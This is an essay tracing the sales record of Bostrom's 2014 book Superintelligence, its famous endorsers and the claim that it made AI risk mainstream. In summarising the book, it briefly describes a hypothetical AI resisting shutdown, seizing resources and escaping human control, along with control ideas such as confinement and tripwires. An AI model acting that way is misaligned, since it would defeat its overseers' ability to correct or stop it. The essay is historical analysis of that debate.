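# Bostrom's Superintelligence as a bestseller and the claim that it brought AI risk into the mainstream

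## The book, its place on the New York Times list and its sales

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could happen if machines became much more intelligent than people. Oxford University Press publishes it, and booksellers advertise it as "A New York Times bestseller". Elon Musk and Bill Gates recommended it. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often credit it with creating mainstream concern about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI escapes human control and causes a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. The bestseller claim is the easiest part of this account to check, because there are records of list rankings and sales.

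Bostrom grew up in Sweden and studied physics, computational neuroscience and mathematical logic alongside philosophy. He came to Oxford as a postdoctoral fellow. According to the journalist Tom Ough in *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) there in 2005 with a small share of a very large gift from the computing entrepreneur James Martin. The money was meant to last three years, but the institute stayed open until April 2024. Anders Sandberg, one of its first researchers, writes in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024) that *Superintelligence* came about more or less by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on existential risks, the ways in which humanity could die out early or lose its long-term potential, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became the book. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011,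 more than three years before publication.

Bostrom argues that nobody knows when machines will match human intelligence, and that it could take years or centuries. Once they do, he thinks a superintelligence would probably follow surprisingly fast, since a machine able to improve its own design could use each improvement to find the next. He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Such a machine need not be benevolent. Bostrom holds that a system's capability and its goals are independent, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. He also holds that machines with very different final goals would all have reason to keep themselves running, protect their goals from change and acquire resources as steps toward those goals. A machine whose only aim was to settle a mathematical conjecture could have reason to turn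 the whole Earth into computing hardware and to resist anyone who tried to switch it off.

Bostrom uses the term "control problem" for the task of building such a machine so that it benefits people, and he thinks people have to solve it before the first superintelligence exists. The publisher's description, reproduced on the Oxford Martin School's *Superintelligence* (2014) page, compares our position with that of gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on themselves. People have the advantage of moving first. Much of the book discusses how to use that advantage, for instance by confining the machine, setting tripwires, or giving it values compatible with human survival. In the Oxford Martin School notice for publication day, Bostrom called the overall problem "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced".

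### Publication and the first reviews

The hardback came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States two months later. Booksellers such as Complete Book, in its *Superintelligence* listing, give the American date as 3 September, while other references give 1 September. Americans had been able to pre-order the book since early in the year, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that works on AI risk, told its newsletter subscribers that the American and British Amazon sites were taking orders. MIRI's director at the time had already read the book three times. In mid-July BillK (2014), in a message headed *Superintelligence*, told a transhumanist mailing list that Amazon in Britain now had the book, while Americans could still only pre-order it.

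The first newspaper reviews were British. Clive Cookson, science editor of the *Financial Times*, reviewed the book on 13 July. He wrote that the prose at times "veers into opaque language", which he attributed to Bostrom being a philosophy professor. But the argument persuaded him, and he thought the risk large enough for society to start work now on giving future machines good values. The *Financial Times* also put the book at the top of its summer science reading list (MIRI, 2014).

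Caspar Henderson was less enthusiastic in the *Guardian* on 17 July, in a joint review with a book by James Lovelock. He pointed out that the most sophisticated machines so far were intelligent only in a limited sense, and that as early as the 1960s people had wrongly expected AI to overtake humans soon. Still, he advised against dismissing the possibility. *The Economist* took a similar view on 9 August, writing that much of the book consisted of "speculations built upon plausible conjecture" but that the subject deserved hard thinking even if the prospect looked remote. The next day Tom Chivers reviewed it in the *Telegraph* under a headline that called it "a hard read", though he found it worth the effort. The paperback's endorsements, as reprinted on BookCurl's *Superintelligence* page, include the *Sunday Telegraph*'s "A damn hard read".

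Reviewers disagreed about how readable the book was. One in the *Journal of Experimental & Theoretical Artificial Intelligence* praised its clear style and lack of jargon. But *Superintelligence* (2017), a review of the paperback in *Information Research*, warned that the book was not an easy read and that Bostrom had produced nothing one could describe as popular science. The trade data are consistent with the second view, at least for the first edition. Bulk Bookstore's *Superintelligence* entry for the 2014 hardback lists the intended audience as "Professional and scholarly", while the listing for the American paperback of May 2016 is "General/trade".

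### Number 17 in science

On 8 September 2014 the *New York Times* published its ranking of the best-selling science books for August. *Superintelligence* was number 17.

The New York Times science list covered a month of sales in one subject. Most people who hear "New York Times bestseller" think of the paper's weekly hardcover nonfiction list, where a book competes with memoirs by politicians and television stars as well as with history and current affairs. To reach the middle of the science list, a book had to outsell most other science books. That is a real achievement for a demanding work from a university press, but it takes far fewer copies than a place on the weekly list.

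Three days later, on 11 September, the New York Times announced 12 new monthly lists and a redesigned page in the printed Book Review that would carry four niche lists each week in rotation. The ten subjects in the rotation included Science, Humor, Travel, Celebrities, Animals and Sports. The paper did not describe the Science list as entirely new. Publishers Weekly, the American book trade's magazine, reported the same changes. The August list came out before the redesign, so the wider set of lists and the print space that came with it had no effect on the book's rank that month.

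Two later books on related subjects show the difference in scale more clearly. William MacAskill, also an Oxford philosopher, published *What We Owe the Future* in 2022, which argues for giving much more weight to the interests of future generations. It reached number 7 on the weekly hardcover nonfiction list, with a dagger beside the title, which the *Times* prints when some shops report bulk orders. Some of these orders came from events and university reading groups, though someone who worked on the launch said these purchases were a minority of sales.

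The other book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is closer in subject to *Superintelligence*. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, published it on 16 September 2025. It argues that superintelligent AI built with present methods would kill everyone. It appeared on the *Times* lists dated 5 October 2025 for hardcover nonfiction and for combined print and e-book nonfiction. Both are general weekly lists, like the one MacAskill's book reached. Judging by the August 2014 ranking, *Superintelligence* became a bestseller on a narrower list than the other two books did.

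The line on the cover is true in that the *New York Times* ranked the book on a list of best sellers, and using the phrase this way is accepted practice in the trade. But it leaves out the list's subject, the book's rank and the fact that the list covered a month, so a buyer in a bookshop will almost certainly imagine something grander. Bostrom, on the page for his later book *Deep Utopia*, calls *Superintelligence* "a surprise New York Times bestseller", and Sandberg also uses the phrase without naming a list. The book may have made one of the general lists later, but the placing with a date and rank is on the science list.

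The August ranking covers a month before the book's official American release, but it seems that some copies were already on sale. Amazon's American page for *Superintelligence*, archived on 11 September 2014, includes a review of the Kindle edition from 25 August, marked as a verified purchase. Americans could therefore buy the e-book at least a week before the hardback's official date. Some shops may also have sold the hardback early, as American shops did with other books at the time. Randall Munroe's *What If?*, for example, had 563 recorded sales from before its first full week on sale. Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter on 3 August, when most Americans who wanted a copy would have had to order it in advance or buy the e-book.

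### What the early sales figures allow

On 11 September, just after the American release, the same archived page showed the book at number 1,284 among all books on Amazon's American site, a rough indication of demand. It had 44 customer reviews, averaging 4.4 out of five stars, and the hardback was in stock at $21.60.

Amazon constantly recalculates its sales ranks from recent orders, so a single capture showing the book at 1,284 means only that roughly 1,300 books were selling faster on Amazon at that moment. The rank cannot be converted into copies sold. The reviews are not a reliable count of buyers either, because at least two of the most prominent ones came from people who had received the book free through Amazon's Vine programme, one of them as early as 15 July. Amazon also listed the book as frequently bought together with *Our Final Invention*, an earlier book on the dangers of AI,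 so some of the first buyers were probably already interested in the subject. For a $29.95 hardback from an academic press, 1,284 is a very good rank, though it is far below the top hundred.

Counts of copies sold are harder to find, but Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* list can be used to set an upper limit. It ranks the 25 best-selling recent hardbacks each week, using figures from BookScan, which records print sales at American shops that report to it. *Superintelligence* is not on the list for the last week of August 2014, the week of its American publication, or the week after publication. If the book was eligible, it sold no more copies in each of those weeks than the title in 25th place.

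| Week ending (2014) | Copies sold by number 25 | Copies sold by *What If?* |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | 1,684 | not on the list |
| 7 September | 2,210 | 35,486 |
| 14 September | 3,260 | 17,068 |

In the week it came out in America, *Superintelligence* sold at most about 2,200 hardbacks through the shops that BookScan covers. *What If?* came out in the same week and sold at least sixteen times as many. Over the three weeks, *Superintelligence* sold at most 7,154 copies, and the true figure could be a good deal lower because the lists don't show how far below 25th place it came.

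The ceiling applies only to sales that BookScan records, which exclude e-books, sales at shops that do not report, and all sales abroad, where the book had been available for two months. E-books may have mattered more than usual for a book about AI that Kindle owners could buy before the hardback's official date. But even if the missing American sales equalled the most BookScan could have recorded, the American total for publication week would still be under 4,500 copies, about an eighth of what *What If?* sold in print alone.

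*Superintelligence* was most likely eligible for the list but did not sell enough copies to appear on it. Its category leaves some doubt. The list counts both a *Dungeons & Dragons* rulebook and a volume of poems as nonfiction, but it might conceivably have excluded a hardback that the trade classified as "Professional and scholarly". Having an academic publisher did not disqualify a book. Thomas Piketty's long economics book, from Harvard's Belknap Press, was at number 20 in the last week of August with 1,806 copies, after 22 weeks on the list.

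This is consistent with the book ranking 17th on the New York Times science list. That list excludes cookbooks, diet books and political memoirs, so a book can rank well on it by selling a few hundred or a couple of thousand copies a week. But the BookScan figures make it very unlikely that the book was near the top of American nonfiction when it came out.

The person who worked on the launch of MacAskill's book recalled in 2022 that *Superintelligence* had sold out or run low early on, with shipping delays on launch day. They gave this as a reason for collecting early orders for MacAskill's book, so that its publisher would print enough copies. A reprint can take more than a month. The account is plausible and fits Bostrom's own word "surprise", but it came eight years after the event and gave no print run. Amazon's American site had the hardback in stock on 11 September, so any shortage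 there had either ended by then or not yet begun. Publishers print very few copies of a typical philosophy book, so a shortage may reflect a small printing as much as a large number of buyers.

### Total sales

The University of Oxford reported that *Superintelligence* had sold over 250,000 copies worldwide and been translated into 31 languages. The figures appear in *AI: Alignment, Policy and Governance*, a case study that Oxford submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework, the national exercise that grades British universities on their research. The case study covers 2014 to the end of 2020.

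The figure deserves some caution, because universities write these case studies to show that their research had an effect outside academia, and funding depends on the grade. The University of Oxford did not break the total down by year, country or format, so it is unclear whether it includes e-books, audiobooks or translations. Another number in the same document shows how generous such counting can be. The university wrote that the book had "reached over 7,000,000 people", and also reported over 4.8 million views of Bostrom's TED talk on the TED site and over 2.2 million on YouTube, which add up to exactly seven million. Those are views of a short talk, presumably including some repeat views, and very few of them need have had anything to do with the book.

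The sales figure is more believable, because publishers routinely count copies sold and Bostrom's university could have asked its own press. Oxford University Press, in its *Annual Report of the Delegates of the University Press 2014/15* (2015), placed *Superintelligence* first among the year's "conspicuous publishing successes". It gave no number of copies there, but elsewhere in the report it considered sales of 33,000 worth mentioning for *Cybersecurity and Cyberwar*, another of its 2014 titles. A quarter of a million would be more than seven times as many.

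By the standard of the general bestseller lists, a quarter of a million copies is a respectable total, but it was slow to build. If the total dates from October 2020, as the viewing figures for the talk do, it works out at about 40,000 copies a year worldwide, or some 770 a week. *What If?* sold nearly as many in America in its first week as *Superintelligence* sold worldwide in an average year. Ben Carson's political book *One Nation*, published in May 2014, had sold more than 270,000 print copies in America alone by mid-September. The average doesn't show any peaks in sales, and copies sold since 2020, including any sold after the release of ChatGPT, would be additional. But it does suggest that the book could sell so many copies and barely appear on the lists in its first weeks because it kept selling for years.

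## What Musk, Gates and other famous readers said

Booksellers advertise *Superintelligence* by naming its famous readers as well as by calling it a bestseller, and journalists tend to mention these readers together. Al-Sibai (2025), in *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning*, describes Bostrom as "beloved by" Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. The article links Musk's name to an Oxford article about his funding of research there, Gates's to a report on two books he had recommended, and Altman's to a post on his own blog.

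People sometimes recommend books they disagree with, and a reader who shares a book's worry may have had it for years before reading the book. If Superintelligence persuaded Musk to fear AI, Bostrom deserves some of the credit for what Musk went on to say and fund, but Musk may have already feared AI and only given the book publicity.

### Musk

On 3 August 2014 Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, wrote on Twitter, "Worth reading Superintelligence by Bostrom. We need to be super careful with AI ..." Pasick's *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* reproduced this tweet and another from the same day, in which Musk hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence" and added that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and loads its operating system, after which it is no longer needed.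 Musk feared that humanity might likewise bring about machine intelligence and then no longer be needed.

Musk recommended the book and shared Bostrom's worry, though "worth reading" is fairly modest praise. Pasick noted that Musk had also endorsed a similar book, James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*.

Musk was worried about AI before the book came out. In June 2014, the month before British publication, he told CNBC that he had invested in two AI companies, DeepMind and Vicarious. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk* quotes him as saying that he wasn't looking for a return and wanted to "keep an eye on what's going on" because he saw "potentially a dangerous outcome", which he illustrated with *The Terminator* and a Monty Python sketch. His worry is unlikely to have come from Vicarious. Business Insider India's *Elon Musk* quotes one of the company's advisers, the Berkeley professor Bruno Olshausen,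 who did not think AI was at a point where people should worry about losing control of it.

Musk has since dated his concern to 2012. In *Complaint* (Musk, 2024), the filing that began his first lawsuit against OpenAI, he says he discussed the dangers of AI that year with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis at the SpaceX factory. In 2013 he argued with Larry Page, then head of Google, warning that AI might make "our species irrelevant or even extinct". Page replied that this would just be the next stage of evolution. When Musk learned at the end of 2013 that Google planned to buy DeepMind, he tried to raise the money to buy it himself. The complaint names Stephen Hawking and the computer scientist Bill Joy as people who had raised such concerns before Musk, but it does not mention Bostrom in its account of how Musk's own concern grew.

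Musk's legal complaint is weak evidence of what shaped his views on AI, because he wanted to show the court that OpenAI existed to counter Google, and his reading would not have helped with that. But the CNBC interview dates from the time and shows that he was worried before he could have bought the book.

The book may still have made Musk more worried. In June he spoke of a potentially dangerous outcome. In October, at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) symposium, he called AI "our biggest existential threat" and compared work on it to "summoning the demon". He wanted governments to start regulating it, and said HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" next to what was possible. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* linked these remarks to the "heavy reading" he had apparently been doing. That seems plausible,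 since he had recommended the book between the two appearances. But Google had also bought DeepMind that year, which by his own account troubled him deeply, so it is hard to tell how much of the change came from Bostrom.

Musk has since become more cheerful about the idea that humanity is a boot loader for machine intelligence. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), he now thinks humanity might count spreading superintelligence beyond Earth as a success, though he still warns about the risks.

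### Gates

On 28 January 2015, during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, a user asked Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be and whether encryption could offer any protection. Gates did not address encryption. "I am in the camp that is concerned about super intelligence," he wrote. He expected machines to do many human jobs first without being superintelligent, which he thought would be good if people managed it well. A few decades later, he thought, they would be intelligent enough to be a concern. He agreed with "Elon Musk and some others" and did not understand why some people were not concerned. The Fiscal Times (2015) reported his opinion the same day and called it "somewhat surprising". Gates did not mention Bostrom or the book in his answer, which Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking* printed in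 full.

Bill Gates recommended the book on 29 March 2015 at the Boao Forum, an annual conference in the Chinese province of Hainan. The South China Morning Post describes the session as a breakfast panel with Musk and Robin Li, chief executive of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Liu (2015) reported that day in *Tech tycoons' take on innovation in BFA* that Gates had agreed with Musk and mentioned *Superintelligence*.

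*Bill Gates and Elon Musk on the "Huge Challenge" of Artifical Intelligence* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), gives a fuller account. Musk returned to the nuclear comparison from his tweet, arguing that releasing nuclear energy is easy but containing it safely is very difficult. He wanted people to put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. Gates said he saw the risk the same way and would "highly recommend" Bostrom's book. In *Gates & Musk discuss AI* (2015), the MIT physicist Max Tegmark also quotes Gates on people who dismissed the concern: "How can they not see what a huge challenge this is?" Gates had called the new research programme of Tegmark's Future of Life Institute, which Musk had supported with $10 million, "absolutely fantastic".

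The *New York Times* ranking was more than four months old by January 2015, so neither the Reddit answer nor the Boao recommendation can have helped the book onto the list. They may well have helped it keep selling.

Gates recommended the book and shared its worry, but there is little evidence that it persuaded him. In January he named only Musk as agreeing with him. He may have read Bostrom's book by then, but he did not mention it when someone asked him directly about superintelligence.

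*Bill Gates on Reddit* (Hutt, 2016) reported that Gates repeated his agreement with Musk and Hawking in another Reddit session in March 2016. On 1 June 2016, at the Code Conference, a meeting of technology executives, he recommended *Superintelligence* again, along with *The Master Algorithm* by Pedro Domingos. The pairing made this a different sort of recommendation. *The Master Algorithm* introduces machine learning, and Domingos thinks that a single algorithm able to learn everything would be among the greatest advances in the history of science. Gates called AI "the holy grail" and the most exciting thing going on, and Melinda Gates added that there had been "a lot of AI books" in his bag. Quartz's *Bill Gates says these are the two books we should all read* presented the pair as reading for people who want to understand AI, and someone could follow that advice without becoming alarmed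 about it.

### Altman and the founding of OpenAI

Of the book's famous readers, Altman seems the most likely to have been persuaded by it. In 2015 he ran Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley company that funds and advises start-ups. On 25 February that year, in a blog post titled *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He explained that a machine could kill everyone without being evil if it was indifferent to people while pursuing some other goal. He then added in brackets that Bostrom's "excellent book" was "the best thing I've seen on this topic".

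Altman's argument is very close to Bostrom's, and he credits *Superintelligence* right beside it. But he also drew on his time as a student in Stanford's AI laboratory, where he had learned that programs often achieve their goals in ways nobody predicted. He had already written publicly about AI's importance in 2014. Barrat's book makes a similar argument about machines that protect themselves and gather resources. Altman did not say which of these had convinced him.

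Ten months after the post, Altman and Musk announced OpenAI, with themselves as co-chairs. It became one of the world's leading AI companies, but Bostrom's book may not have been the main reason they founded it. Musk's lawsuit has made some of the founding correspondence public, and the reasons in it are mostly about Google.

According to Musk, Altman emailed him on 25 May 2015 to say he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. Altman thought the answer was "almost definitely not", and that if so, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he sent a detailed proposal for a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." Neither man mentions Bostrom in the passages that Musk's lawyers quoted. The lawyers also quoted Altman's February post at some length to show that he had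 claimed to share Musk's fears, but they left out his praise for Bostrom's book.

The founders gave a similar explanation in public. Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that they wanted AI "to be widespread" and thought many AIs were probably better than a few. Altman spoke of "individual empowerment". Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) excerpts the interview.

Musk told the same story under oath when the case reached a federal court in Oakland in April 2026. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'speciesist,'" he testified, as quoted in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*. He meant someone who cares more about humans than about AI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) called the story "oft-told". Fortune (2026) reported that he also brought up *The Terminator*, as he had on CNBC twelve years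 earlier, with *Star Trek* as the happier alternative. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, according to KTVU's *Live updates*.

Musk and Altman, OpenAI's co-chairs, had both publicly recommended *Superintelligence* before they founded it, and the book probably helped Altman explain the danger. But the reasons given for starting a company in the emails, the interview and the testimony are rivalry with Google and the wish to spread AI widely. Musk says his quarrel with Page happened in 2013, before the book was published.

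### From remarks to blurbs

The Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, put short quotations from Gates, Musk and Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of AI research at Stanford, at the top of its web page for the book. Gates's reads "I highly recommend this book." Musk's reads "Worth reading… We need to be super careful with AI." Nilsson thought every intelligent person should read it.

The dots in Musk's quotation replace the title and author, which is harmless. But the institute also dropped his last sentence, which compared AI with nuclear weapons, without marking the cut. The remaining words are accurate, but the cut makes a rather alarming tweet look like an ordinary blurb. The dropped sentence had attracted most of the attention. Pasick, IBTimes UK and Business Insider India all put "more dangerous than nukes" in their headlines and left Bostrom out of them. IBTimes UK described *Superintelligence*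 as a book that "involves a robot uprising", which suggests that the reporter had not read it.

At publication, Oxford University Press had a different kind of quotation, from Tegmark, the astronomer Martin Rees and Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard textbook on AI. In August 2014, Business Insider India quoted Rees, who called the book "original and well-argued" and thought it might change the minds of people who regarded an AI takeover as mere science fiction.

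Publishers usually get such quotations by sending advance copies to people they expect to be sympathetic. Rees had co-founded the Cambridge centre and Tegmark the Future of Life Institute, so both were already committed to the cause. Their praise, and especially Russell's, is decent evidence that serious scientists respected the argument. But it could not have reached an audience nearly as large as Musk's or Gates's, and neither man seems to have spoken at the publisher's request.

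### Whether the tweet sold the book

Musk's tweet came at the start of the month in which the book reached number 17 on the *Times* science list. The tweet may have put it there, but the timing alone doesn't prove that. Ough calls the book "a wild success" and mentions the praise from Musk and Gates in the next sentence, though he gives part of the credit to Bostrom's storytelling.

Musk had a "million-or-so" followers at the time, according to Arena Magazine's *The Silicon Man*, and news sites repeated the book's title to many more people. If one follower in a thousand had bought a copy, that would have been about 1,000 sales, which could have mattered a good deal on a list limited to science books.

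But the American hardback was not officially out until September. Shops normally record a pre-order as a sale when they ship the book, so most of the hardbacks that Americans ordered because of the tweet would have counted towards September. The tweet could have affected the August ranking only through hardbacks that shops released early or, if the *Times* counted them, e-books. The September figures show no sign of heavy pre-ordering either, since the book missed the Publishers Weekly top 25 even in publication week.

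British newspapers reviewed the book both before and after the tweet, which gave people other reasons to buy it. Monthly sales figures cannot separate the effect of the reviews from that of the tweet.

Daily sales figures might show whether Musk's tweet sold books. Oxford University Press would need to release its sales by day, country and format for July to September 2014, and Amazon its daily pre-orders. Britain would be the best place to look, because the hardback had been on sale there for a month and no major newspaper review appeared between the tweet on 3 August and *The Economist*'s review on 9 August. A jump in British sales in those few days would be good evidence that the tweet sold books, especially if American pre-orders rose at the same time. The same method would work for Gates, using the weeks around 29 March 2015, when the book was no longer new and few other things would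 have caused a sudden rise. It is reasonable to think that Musk's tweet sold some copies, but without these figures nobody can say whether the book would have made the bestseller list anyway.

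## Who says the book made AI risk mainstream, and what the public had heard before

The earliest version of the mainstream claim is probably in Oxford University Press's advertising text for booksellers, which the Norwegian shop Akademika reproduces: "This seminal book injects the topic of superintelligence into the academic and popular mainstream." The press seems to have written this before the book came out, which would make it a forecast. An author's note on the same page mentions "a forthcoming book on Superintelligence", and the table of contents ends with a chapter called "Nut-Cutting Time", which became "Crunch time" in the printed book. But the page also carries later praise from Musk and Gates, so the press must have updated parts of it and could have added the sentence then.

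Bostrom's university, Oxford, later made a similar claim in its case study for the 2021 research assessment. It wrote that the book "sparked a worldwide debate about the dangers of unsafe AI" and that before it there had been "a distinct lack of rigorous mainstream and academic exploration" of what advanced AI would mean. Neither source is neutral, since the publisher wanted to sell copies and the university wanted a good grade.

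Bostrom was more careful when Andy Fitch interviewed him for *Letter from Utopia*. The interview is undated, but Fitch refers to a 2016 book by the economist Robin Hanson as new. Bostrom said one of his aims had been to draw more attention to the risk, and that he now considered this aim achieved. He did not say how much of the attention was due to the book.

People with less at stake have made the claim too. In November 2015, a commentator at Doof Media (2015) argued that the book's release had changed how people treated AI risk, because an Oxford professor gave the subject credibility. Quillette's *'Superintelligence,' Ten Years On* (2024) makes the claim most boldly, holding the book responsible, "more than any other book on the topic", for moving concerns about AI safety from "silly" to "serious". This praise carries more weight because its author thinks Bostrom's argument is mostly wrong.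 But the same paragraph attributes lawmakers' interest mainly to what OpenAI had built since the book came out.

Two writers in 2025 gave the credit to people rather than to the book. Al-Sibai credits Bostrom with bringing superintelligence "into the public psyche". Ough writes that researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute "ushered" the concept into bestseller lists, serious academic study and United Nations headquarters, where Bostrom briefed a committee in October 2015. Ough interviewed Bostrom and Sandberg for his chapter and is fond of the institute, though he also reports its critics' views.

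Burden and colleagues (2023) give the most cautious version of the claim in an academic paper, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*. They write that the book brought the concern to a wider audience and that the publicity "may have contributed" to the later growth in research and funding.

These writers disagree about whether the public became aware of the risk or began to take it seriously. But for the book to deserve the credit, four things have to be true:

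1. Before July 2014, AI risk was a fringe topic.
2. The book reached the public, or reached people the public listens to.
3. The book caused their concern.
4. Afterwards, AI risk was a mainstream topic.

The last of these depends on polls, press coverage and funding. The others can largely be tested with dates.

### What the public had heard by July 2014

Almost everyone in 2014 must have already heard of the idea of machines turning on people. *Machine Smart*, a review of *Superintelligence* in Issues in Science and Technology, traced it from the golems of the Talmud to the science fiction of Isaac Asimov and Vernor Vinge, and concluded, "Now philosophers have their turn." A better test of whether the book brought AI risk into the mainstream is how many people had already heard the idea as a serious prediction rather than as a story.

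Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, gave such a warning in April 2000 in a long essay for *Wired* magazine, "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could make humans an endangered species, and that people might have to give up some kinds of research. Joy traced his unease to a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected intelligent machines soon and looked forward to them. It is hard to say how many people read the essay, but Musk named Joy in his 2024 lawsuit as someone who had raised the alarm before he did.

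Kurzweil's own book, *The Singularity Is Near*, followed in 2005. The singularity is the point when machines improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee what comes next, and Kurzweil predicted it for 2045. His publisher also advertises the book as a *New York Times* bestseller. In February 2011 *Time*, which then had a circulation of more than three million, put his prediction on its cover. So a large audience had heard of superintelligence years before Bostrom's book, but mostly as good news. Kurzweil discussed the dangers but was confident that people could manage them.

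James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, published in October 2013, was much closer to *Superintelligence*. Barrat explained how a machine with human-level intelligence might improve itself until nobody could control it, and he interviewed Kurzweil, Yudkowsky and others. There are no sales figures to go by, but the press noticed the book. A *Washington Post* columnist wrote about it, and the *Huffington Post* put it on its list of the year's definitive technology books. The psychologist Gary Marcus, writing on the *New Yorker*'s website, doubted that existing AI had the drives for self-preservation that worried Barrat, but thought Barrat was right to raise the matter.

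On 1 May 2014 the British newspaper *The Independent* published *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), by Hawking, then the most famous scientist alive, and three colleagues. His co-authors were Russell and two physicists at MIT, Tegmark and the Nobel laureate Frank Wilczek. Prompted by *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film then in cinemas, the four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They wrote that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but might also be the last. They credited the mathematician Irving Good with the argument, made in 1965, that machines could repeatedly improve their own design, and they took the word "singularity" from Vinge. They named the Future of Humanity Institute as one of four organisations doing serious work on the problem,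 but did not mention Bostrom or his book.

An earlier version was online by 22 April, when the blogger Eugene Wei quoted from it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. Other outlets soon picked up the article. io9's *Stephen Hawking Says A.I. Could Be Our 'Worst Mistake In History'* misstated it slightly, since the mistake the four had in mind was complacency about AI. The reporter welcomed Hawking's help in publicizing the threat, and noted that io9, a science and science fiction site, had already discussed it "extensively".

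Bostrom and his colleagues had also been talking to the public. In *Human Extinction*, a March piece in *The Atlantic*, Bostrom (2012) said he thought the biggest existential risks would come from future technology, and named machine intelligence as one of the technologies that could lead to new kinds of weapons. In May 2014, two months before the book, two researchers from his institute answered questions from the public on Reddit. *From human extinction to super intelligence, two futurists explain* (Sandberg, 2014) contains the highlights.

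Anyone who followed technology news before July 2014 had probably come across AI risk. A better defence of the claim that the book made it mainstream is that people had heard of AI risk but had not taken it seriously. Joy was a software engineer, Kurzweil an inventor who gave confident dates for his predictions, and Barrat a documentary maker. In 2003 the astronomer Martin Rees placed Vinge and Kurzweil "at the very edge (or even beyond) the visionary fringe", as Burden and colleagues recall, and compared belief in the singularity to belief in the Rapture, when some Christians expect to rise to heaven. In 2014 he praised *Superintelligence* as a book that might make such doubters think again.

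But Rees had changed his attitude before he could have read the finished book. The Cambridge centre he co-founded launched in 2013, according to the *Timeline of AI safety*, and Hawking, Tegmark and Russell were on its advisory board by the time their article appeared (University of Cambridge, 2014). The philosopher David Chalmers had published a long analysis of the singularity in an academic journal in 2010, and Bostrom's institute had been at Oxford since 2005. AI risk therefore already had a little academic standing. Hawking and his co-authors complained that there was little serious research outside the four small organisations they named.

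*Superintelligence* added to that standing. Brundage, then at Arizona State University, submitted a review to the journal *Futures* by 4 September 2014, within days of the American release. The review, *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015), treats the book as a contribution to research on responsible innovation. But the argument took place mainly outside academic journals. *The Philosopher of Doomsday*, a New Yorker profile of Bostrom from November 2015, noted that much of the debate was taking place in blogs and the popular press.

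### Whether the book alarmed its famous readers

The suggestion that the book caused the famous warnings goes back at least to late 2015, when Ben Goertzel (2015) suggested in a review for the *Journal of Evolution and Technology* that it had perhaps helped to alarm Gates, Musk and Hawking. Goertzel was trying to build human-level AI himself and thought Bostrom exaggerated the danger.

Hawking's article appeared two months before the British hardback, so neither the book's sales nor its reviews can have prompted it. An early draft might have. Bostrom's institute had circulated a manuscript in 2011, and two of Hawking's co-authors, Russell and Tegmark, supplied advance praise for the finished book. If either had read a draft by April, some of Bostrom's thinking may have reached the article through them. But Hawking and his co-authors could have taken their whole argument from Good's 1965 work,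 and they cited him for it. Even if a draft did influence the article, that would be evidence that Bostrom's ideas were influential, but not that a bestseller changed the public's mind.

Musk had voiced his worry on television in June 2014, also before publication. Of the three men, only Gates gave his first well-known warning after the book came out. He gave it in January 2015 and did not mention the book. Goertzel's suggestion could therefore be true of Gates. It could be true of Musk only if the book strengthened a fear he already had, and it is unlikely to be true of Hawking.

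Goertzel offered this explanation only as a possibility, and in the paragraph before it he gave a different one. He wrote that recent successes in AI had persuaded the world that machines might soon become much more intelligent, and that this apparent progress had led Musk, Hawking and Gates to speak out. He also wrote that strangers used to call him crazy when he told them about his work. By 2015 they were just as likely to ask whether Google had already done it, and then whether Hawking wasn't worried that such a machine would kill everybody.

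He also questioned how much of the argument was Bostrom's, since he found nearly all the book's core ideas in what Yudkowsky had been writing online for about 15 years. He credited Bostrom with setting them out systematically, with the rigour of a good analytic philosopher, so that sober people had to take them seriously. This supports the claim that the book gave the idea standing, but weakens any claim that Bostrom discovered the problem. In a hostile talk in 2016, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski likewise called the book a synthesis of "the alarmist view of AI". He added that Hawking, Musk and many Silicon Valley investors found the argument persuasive, which is plausible but doesn't show that they got it from the book.

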